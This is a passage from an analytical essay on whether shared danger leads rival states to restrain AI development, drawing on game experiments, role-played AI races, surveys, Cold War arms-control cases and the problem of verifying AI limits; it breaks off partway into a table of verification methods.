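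Milinski and colleagues also left out the prize for coming first, which is what makes AI development a race. A student could save money by letting others pay, but nobody won anything by beating the rest of the group. The experiment shows that a shared danger can bring about cooperation when there is no such prize, but not how large the danger must be to outweigh one.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty about a danger threshold affects cooperation in groups of ten. When players knew where the threshold was, groups almost always cooperated to stay clear of it, even if the damage from crossing it was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was.

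An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten people will each lose €50 if their group pays less than a certain amount into a fund. If they know the amount is €100, they can agree to pay €10 each. Once nine have paid, the tenth can avoid losing €50 by paying €10, so that person has no temptation to cheat.

If the amount could instead be anything between €50 and €150, with every value equally likely, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 50 cents to the person who pays and €5 to the group. Uncertainty therefore turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better to keep the euro although the group would be much better off if everybody paid.

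AI looks more like the case where the threshold is uncertain. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers could lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold at all. Each country can therefore tell itself that its own next step probably won't cause a loss of control. The more hopeful models of shared danger partly assume this uncertainty away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms can see when they are about to pass the safety threshold.

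Better knowledge of the threshold could help even if it were imperfect. In the example, if the group could narrow the range to less than €50, each euro spent within it would be worth more than a euro to the person who paid, and cooperation could hold again. Research on which AI capabilities are dangerous might therefore do more for restraint than research on how terrible a disaster would be. But a known threshold also encourages everyone to go right up to it, which is safe only if the estimate is right.

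### Role-played AI races

Role-playing games combine a prize, a rival and a shared danger. In the best documented, Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

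In each turn, a team decides how to use its researchers and takes up to two political actions of its own invention, such as hiring a rival's staff, blockading a port or proposing a treaty. It can keep these secret. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, another roll determines whether the system is safe, and a single unsafe system means the story ends badly for everyone.

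The facilitators mostly describe how often things happened in words instead of counts:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI together | In a few games |
| A party to such an agreement broke it | Commonly |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
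| A team delayed its final deployment because of safety concerns | Never |

The last row is the most striking, because the facilitators explicitly offered teams this choice in almost every game, and many players knew and cared about the dangers of AI. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. So ignorance of the danger probably does not explain why these players raced.

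The game gave teams little reason to wait, though. They often completed the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a delay would have meant finishing the game without it. Players suffered no real harm if a reckless bet destroyed the game's world. The game also had victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is another's loss.

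The game's design favoured a race in other ways. The designers had companies get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, and made technology advance faster than they expected in reality. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator might ask each one in private whether it wanted to cheat. This is a fair way to find out whether teams would cheat, but it also suggests cheating to them.

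The way the evidence was gathered is another weakness. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper from their own recollections. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who had run none of these games, led the session in which they compared their impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all of this and warn that facilitators could push the story in particular directions.

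These games were mainly educational. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), by the game's designers, recommends role-play both for exploring plausible futures and for raising awareness. A game meant to teach the dangers of racing is likely to include a race.

Players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators report that teams playing China were at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States, and more consistent. This is evidence of how such players imagine Chinese leaders, not of how those leaders would actually behave.

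The games are more useful for showing how a race can develop. Theft of models and research secrets was one of the most common events, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so a race did not always have a single winner. The attacks by teams that fell behind resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but the threat of attack evidently did not stop the leaders in those games from going ahead.

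The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an earlier agreement that whoever got the most advanced AI would respect the other side's independence. They could not say what would make the winner keep its word. This is the commitment problem from the previous section, which the players apparently ran into on their own.

In the games that went better, teams usually cooperated early and sometimes paused before anyone had built AGI, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators concede that such pauses may be less realistic. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but that did not guarantee a good ending.

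### What the public wants

Governments also answer to the public. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and included an experiment on an AI arms race with China. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, one about the risks of an arms race, one about common humanity, or no message. Everyone then rated two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

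On average, people mildly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on one hardly predicted their answers on the other. Only the message about risks had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist message did not increase that agreement, and no message clearly increased support for cooperation.

This result fits poorly with Sears's historical finding that appeals to national security usually won. But Sears studied what governments did, while Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read one short text, with nobody arguing against it and no crisis in the news. A warning about shared danger may persuade members of the public in a calm moment but still lose the argument among officials.

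In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked US adults to choose between AI safety rules and faster development. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

That question didn't mention a rival, and many respondents may have been thinking about their personal data. Someone can favour slower development in general but still object to slowing down while China does not. Zhang and Dafoe's results suggest that many Americans would accept both more military AI and more cooperation, which would leave a president free to choose either. Neither survey can show how much voters would give up for the policy they prefer, because respondents didn't have to give up anything to support it.

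### Where the results conflict

The size of the danger strongly affected how the students played in the climate experiment but had very little effect on the strangers in the race, possibly because the students would all have lost together, while each racer risked only their own winnings. The way the risk built up may matter as much. A group that fell one euro short of its target faced the whole risk, while each extra Unsafe move in the nine-round race added only a ninth of the maximum. Sensible people could therefore take the danger into account in both games but hold back only in the climate game.

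AI policy contains both kinds of decision. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the climate game, because a single serious breach could defeat its purpose. A developer that skips a test or releases a model a month early makes a small cut to safety, as the racers did. So a shared danger might sustain a ban without preventing safety from gradually eroding. To test this properly, an experiment would need to vary the prize and a shared disaster separately within the same race, and none of these experiments did.

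The studies also differ on whether people match what they expect a rival to do. Players in the race tended to copy a rival's last move. Finalists on *Golden Balls* paid little attention to promises, even though promises predicted the other person's choice well. The most likely explanation is that the racers could see what their rivals had done, while the finalists had to guess. This suggests that rivals are more likely to match restraint they can see than restraint that is only declared, but also that visible racing can spread.

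The sharpest conflict is between the surveys and the role-played games. Large majorities in surveys say they would accept slower progress for safety, yet no team in 43 games delayed its final deployment for that reason. The teams often faced a competitor about to finish first, which survey respondents do not. Opinion polls may therefore be a poor guide to what leaders will do when a rival is close, even if they are a fair guide to what voters would let a government give up.

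## The Cold War record, case by case

American and Soviet leaders, unlike volunteers in a game, faced a rival whose weapons could destroy their countries. They responded sometimes by building more weapons and sometimes by accepting limits.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already warned President Roosevelt of a future arms race and proposed international control, under which states would jointly regulate atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this radical idea became official American policy within two years.

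In March 1946, a committee under the US officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the most detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. It proposed that a new United Nations agency own every uranium mine and run all atomic work with military uses, because the committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would keep its bombs until the agency existed and then hand them over in phases.

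Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed largely to please Congress, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June. He called it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great-power veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones, all of which belonged to the United States.

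After half a year of talks, the United Nations commission on atomic energy backed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none. But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked the plan. Neither side paused its weapons programme during the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in 1959.

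Many ordinary people and officials feared that the next major war would wipe out cities. But most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to keep their monopoly on the atomic bomb for many of those years. Some called the bomb "the winning weapon". General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

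Stalin seems to have been no more frightened. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal files, he launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, run within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. According to the same account, this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

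The Baruch Plan is not a fair test of the cooperation reading, because neither government greatly feared an arms race. Its failure does count against the looser idea that a vivid danger is enough by itself to make rivals cooperate, since everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

Even frightened leaders would have struggled to agree on which side should act first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium reserves. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed first and then hoped that nobody cheated. Under either plan, the side that acted first would have had to rely on the other's promise, which is an example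 of the commitment problem.

Inspection raised a similar difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the American delegation, said in a 1989 interview for the Truman Library that the Soviet government would accept nothing that opened up its territory. He recalled that Khrushchev later admitted inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

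The plan faced other obstacles too. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, adds that the United States was rapidly demobilising its army and wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death, equal military strength, or leaders who worried far more about an arms race.

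### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen atoms, producing a much larger explosion. Nobody knew how to build one in September 1949, when Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Within two weeks, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to stay ahead by starting an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

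The commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected the new weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, with no upper limit except the difficulty of delivering it. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to renounce it too.

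The commissioners split three to two against building the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, then pressed for work to find out whether it could be built. Truman approved the programme on 31 January 1950, four months after he announced the Soviet test.

| | If only the Soviet Union had the bomb | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Six of the advisers** | American atomic bombs would allow comparable reprisals | Never build it |
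| **Fermi and Rabi** | Atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation | Propose a mutual pledge |
| **Commissioners Dean and Strauss** | Dean feared the effect on Americans and their allies | Approach Moscow in secret, and build if that fails |
| **Joint Chiefs** | "Intolerable" | Find out whether it works |

These people mostly agreed on how destructive the bomb would be. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) told Truman that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that two rival programmes would intensify the arms race. They disagreed about how bad it would be to come second and how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint.

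The six advisers hoped to set an example. The Joint Chiefs replied that an American decision to hold back would not stop anyone else. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, could not see why the Soviet Union would follow the example, and an essay on the decision in The New York Review of Books finds that Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant never gave solid reasons for thinking it would. In the meeting that settled the matter, which lasted seven minutes, Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. (The story comes from an aide to Acheson who was probably repeating what Acheson had told him.)

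This is strong evidence that higher stakes drive rivals to race. The president had a report describing a danger to all humanity, and he decided based on what a rival might do. But he asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, not whether it would build it if the United States also offered to hold back. Like the British officers who wrote about the Persian railway in 1903, he left out the case in which neither side builds.

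Fermi and Rabi had suggested a way to make that case possible. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test this way. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how a detection network picked up the test after 111 false alarms from earthquakes and other natural events, and how further flights then collected air samples for laboratories to analyse. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would therefore have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. According to the essay, no official ever studied the idea, and neither government raised with the other any alternative to building the bomb.

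Soviet cheating would also have done the United States less harm than the Joint Chiefs feared. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, they would have had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by a much larger stock of atomic bombs. Jervis's condition for waiting to see what a rival does was therefore met, at least technically. The essay accepts York's calculation but argues that an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have severely damaged any president who had held back alone, even if the country was safe.

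No one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a test ban, but its programme shows no sign of hesitation. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one, partly powered by fusion, within a year. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a bomb of the more powerful type.

Secrecy narrowed the discussion further. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. When newspapers began to discuss the issue in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate could force a decision on him.

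### The Cuban missile crisis and what followed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks both governments thought war was possible. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

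The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion, and a Soviet submarine that American ships were forcing to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline", in June 1963. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only the treaty counts as restraint, and the sacrifice was limited because both superpowers went on testing underground.

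The crisis helps to explain why the treaty came in 1963, but negotiations had begun in 1958, and public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing since an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew in 1954. Inspection was again the obstacle to a complete ban. The United States wanted seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious underground tremors, and Khrushchev offered three. Both sides could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, so they banned those and still allowed underground tests. This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed 14 years earlier, but by 1963 both countries had the hydrogen bomb.

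The same crisis gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles, because they had publicly backed down against a rival with far more nuclear weapons. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. In 1962, the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Ten years later, it had about 1,500. Some of these missiles were in development before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain the whole build-up.

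Approximate totals of nuclear warheads show how the balance changed:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **1962** | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| **1972** | 26,500 | 15,000 |
| **1986** | 23,300 | 40,000 |

The American figures come from declassified records, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The aftermath of the crisis supports both readings. Leaders feared war enough to talk and to give up one kind of testing, but one of them also armed faster than before for fear of being weaker in the next crisis.

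### Limits on other countries, 1968

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China's first test, in 1964, made the warning more pressing. The Soviet Union especially feared a West German bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants.

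Ireland had first raised the idea ten years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union made real progress only in late 1966, as the Americans gave up a plan to own a nuclear fleet jointly with their European allies, including West Germany.

The treaty worked better than Kennedy's warning might suggest, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. American security guarantees deserve some of the credit, because they reduced allies' need for their own bombs. The rivals cooperated against a shared danger, but most of the restraint fell on other countries. The rivals kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Such a treaty can protect the leading powers' advantage as well as everyone's safety.

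### The 1972 agreements on missiles

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Missile defences threatened this balance because a side that had them might be tempted to strike first. Each side could also overwhelm the other's defences by building more missiles, so both faced an expensive race that might leave neither safer.

President Johnson's government proposed limits in 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first objected that defences were harmless. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 then delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites. They also signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

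This restraint was a sacrifice, since each side gave up the chance of a nationwide shield. The two sides had not recently come close to nuclear war. Unlike in 1946, neither side was far ahead, and both had satellites that could count missile silos. The treaties relied on these satellites and forbade either side to interfere with them.

The agreements also suited both governments for other reasons. American missile defences worked poorly and were unpopular in Congress, and the Vietnam War was straining the budget. The Soviet Union wanted recognition as an equal and better relations with the West while it was quarrelling with China.

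The freeze covered launchers but not warheads. The United States was already putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same, so the number of warheads kept growing under the agreement. According to the 1972 foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, the future of the world might depend on the next round of talks. Baruch had spoken in much the same terms in 1946, so similar warnings accompanied both failed and successful negotiations.

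### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer countries could make them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

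The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments knew little about the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

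This is the closest thing to a test of the six advisers' hope in 1949. The United States unilaterally gave up a terrible weapon, and its rival took advantage. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspectors, nothing could have convinced them otherwise. The Soviet programme continued even after the accident at Sverdlovsk, although an epidemic could have harmed the Soviet Union as much as anyone.

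The breach did the United States less harm than it might have, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country could be wrong about biological weapons and remain secure, but Aschenbrenner thinks this would not be true of superintelligence.

### The war scare of 1983 and the INF Treaty

In 1983 US-Soviet relations were at their worst in two decades. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet missiles that already threatened its allies, and President Reagan had announced research into defenses against nuclear attack. In September Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

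In November NATO, the American-led alliance, rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet forces went on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, though historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack.

The scare affected Reagan. He wrote in his diary that month that the Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech. But the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe when the new American missiles arrived there, and it stayed away for more than a year.

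Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons. In early 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's shield, and that December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

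The treaty came four years after the war scare, so it is hard to give the scare most of the credit. The scare may have made Reagan readier to accept an offer, but the offer came from a new Soviet leader whose country had economic problems. Arneson thought that an enforceable agreement had been hopeless under Stalin and his successors, and that Gorbachev might change this. The treaty covered only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

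### Fear, parity and the means to check

The cases can be compared on the conditions that might explain restraint:

| | Recent near-disaster | Rough parity | Means to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | No | No | Not agreed | No limits |
| **Hydrogen bomb** | No | No | Yes, for tests | Both built it |
| **Partial Test Ban** | Yes | No | Yes | Lasting limits, but more missiles |
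| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | No | Not needed | Yes | Limits mainly on others |
| **1972 missile agreements** | No | Yes | Yes | Limits on launchers and defences |
| **Biological weapons ban** | No | Unclear | No | Large-scale Soviet breach |
| **INF Treaty** | Four years earlier | Yes | Yes | A whole class of missiles destroyed |

Leaders described the stakes as enormous in nearly every case, so high stakes alone cannot explain why only some cases ended in restraint. High stakes may still have been necessary for restraint, since governments would hardly have spent years negotiating over something unimportant.

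The ability to check compliance was the condition most closely associated with success. Every agreement that held for long had it, and the one without it failed badly. But it was not sufficient. A test ban in 1949 could have used the same kind of detection as the 1963 treaty, yet nobody proposed one to Moscow. Parity made it easier to agree on equal limits, but it mattered less for the Partial Test Ban, which the two sides signed when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a state could accept parity without feeling beaten. They see no obvious point at which extra AI capability would stop being useful.

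Near-disaster seems to have affected timing and mood more than the content of agreements. It led to a treaty within a year, in 1963, but also contributed to a build-up, and after 1983 agreement also required a new leader. Most of these agreements limited things the parties could spare, such as tests they could move underground, defences that barely worked or a small part of a huge arsenal. None of them required either superpower to give up its ability to destroy the other.

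The decisions to build weapons took much less time than the agreements to limit them. Truman took four months to approve the hydrogen bomb. The Partial Test Ban took five years from the start of negotiations, the 1972 agreements five years from the first American proposal, and the INF Treaty six years from the start of talks. Agreements this slow can limit a technology that changes over decades, but they could easily come too late for one that changes every few months.

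Seven cases are too few to separate these causes. They all involve the same two rivals, negotiators applied lessons from each agreement to the next, and Soviet records remain much thinner than American ones. Comparative studies of many agreements can test whether the pattern holds more widely.

### The cases nobody could record

Because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, its history may overstate how much nuclear danger makes leaders careful. Suppose that 100 worlds each contain two nuclear rivals. In half of them the leaders are cautious and survive any given crisis 95 per cent of the time, and in the other half they are reckless and survive 60 per cent of the time. After three crises, about 43 of the cautious worlds and 11 of the reckless ones are left. The crises have destroyed most of the reckless worlds without making any leader more careful. If a war leaves no historians, those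 in the surviving worlds will find cautious leaders in four worlds out of five and may wrongly conclude that nuclear danger makes leaders careful.

The problem is smaller for 1962, when a war would have killed huge numbers of people but probably left survivors to record it. It grows with the size of the arsenals, and would be total for an AI disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. It also affects some conclusions more than others. The fact that humanity survived does not explain why Truman ignored Fermi and Rabi, or why satellites made the 1972 agreements possible, and historians can study both questions from documents.

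The bias is most serious for the claim that near-disasters teach restraint, because people could learn only from the crises that stopped short of disaster. If Kennedy's estimate was right, between a third and a half of crises like Cuba would have ended in war. The Partial Test Ban would then look more like the result of a lucky gamble than a sign that frightened leaders find a way out.

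## What makes arms control possible, and whether AI meets the conditions

In the seven Cold War cases, restraint depended more on whether rivals could check each other's compliance than on how frightened they were. Political scientists who have compared other rivals and weapons explain why such checks are so hard to arrange, and much of what they found applies to AI.

### What else inspectors see

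*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also finds out how to attack it. The paper finds the common explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections. Arms control therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage worth exploiting.

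An example with invented numbers shows how these two requirements can clash in their model. As in the earlier example of two states sharing a yearly pie, everything they could divide is worth 10. If they arm against each other, the expense leaves each with 4.5. A deal saves that expense, but it can offer one state at most 5.5, because the other won't accept less than 4.5. The first state could instead start a secret weapons project for 0.1 a year, with a 20 per cent chance of success each year. Success would be worth 9 to it. If the project fails and the rival detects it, the deal ends and the state that cheated gets 4.5.

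An honest state can expect 5.5 next year, while a state that cheats with no chance of being detected can expect 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5.5, or 6.2. Each extra ten percentage points in the chance of detection lowers the cheating state's figure by 0.08, so cheating is no longer better than honesty once that chance reaches about 74 per cent.

Suppose that spies and satellites alone provide a 40 per cent chance. Inspectors could raise it, but what they learned would also help their own state in a conflict, at the other's expense:

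| What the inspecting state gains in a conflict from each extra ten points | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 74% | 100% | Yes |
| **0.05** | 78% | 82% | Barely |
| **0.1** | 85% | 61% | No |

The more the inspecting state could gain by turning on its rival, the more it must get from the deal to keep its word. That leaves less for the inspected state, which then gains less from being honest and needs closer watching. Eventually the inspected state does better by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

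Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, as in the top row, rivals could always make a deal, however decisive the banned weapon. This partly answers the commitment problem, because the shift in power that both sides fear would never begin. But they assume that a cheat makes little progress before its rival can respond. If the secret project in the example had a 30 per cent chance of success in its first year, even certain detection would not deter it.

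### Evidence from three periods

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They chose these cases for their differences in period, weapons and types of state.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both the concealment of weapons and his personal security. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

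Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly switch to military use, and only intrusive inspections could have tracked them. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have exposed how weak its defences were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

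In the Cold War, satellites made the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty, so the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

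The theory could have failed these tests, since the last two settings each include both deals and failures. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the settings were, but not how much of the spending was due to the problem with inspections. Three chosen settings also cannot show how often that problem prevents deals elsewhere.

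### Whether governments want a deal at all

Inspection becomes a problem only once governments want a limit. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act together against threats to all humanity. His dissertation covers three cases: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The memorial article *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes its abstract.

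Sears argues that in each case, the view that humanity needs protection from a technology competes with the view that the nation needs protection from its rivals. Great powers can agree on extraordinary measures if the first view prevails, but usually the second does. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have, and what leaders believe about the threat.

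Three cases are limited evidence for a theory with three explanatory factors, and the AI case was still unfolding when Sears died in 2023. The Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban shows that agreement on a danger is not enough to ensure compliance.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) studies nuclear weapons and climate change and concludes that no attempt to have either treated as a security threat to all humanity has succeeded. This is a strict standard, since rivals did sign nuclear treaties. If that standard is right, the two cases cannot show what success requires, because they include no success to compare with the failures.

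Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, compares military AI only with nuclear weapons, and does so in three ways. He is more hopeful than Sears, arguing that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. But he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when nobody breaks a rule. Much of the shared danger could therefore remain even if a treaty held.

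Maas writes about military uses of AI, whereas a deal to prevent loss of control would have to limit the development of the most capable models. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes the desirability of arms control from its feasibility, and agreements in either area need both. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. Higher stakes mainly affect desirability, and can raise or lower it.

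### What outsiders can see

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of earlier work on verification, a government checking a limit on AI would want to know where the specialised chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) From outside, a government can learn a fair amount about where the chips are, but very little about their use or the models' capabilities.

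In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think satellites and spies can reveal the broad outlines of a rival's investment in computing and electricity, but they do not expect spying to show reliably and continuously what every chip is doing. A large data centre is like a battleship, easy to find and slow to build, but the work inside it is hard to observe from outside, as the output of an aircraft factory was in the 1930s. Rivals could perhaps limit the number of large data centres without inspections, but they would need to look inside to limit what runs there.

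Even a limit on large data centres might not be enough. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on the same kinds of chips. If their proposals work under these conditions, they should also work under easier ones.

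### Looking inside without exposing secrets

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include monitoring features built into chips. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will resist on-site inspection, the most common method in these proposals.

Several newer methods aim to prove that a country is obeying the rules without revealing much else:

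| Method | Stage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and spying** | In use | Little information about what chips compute |
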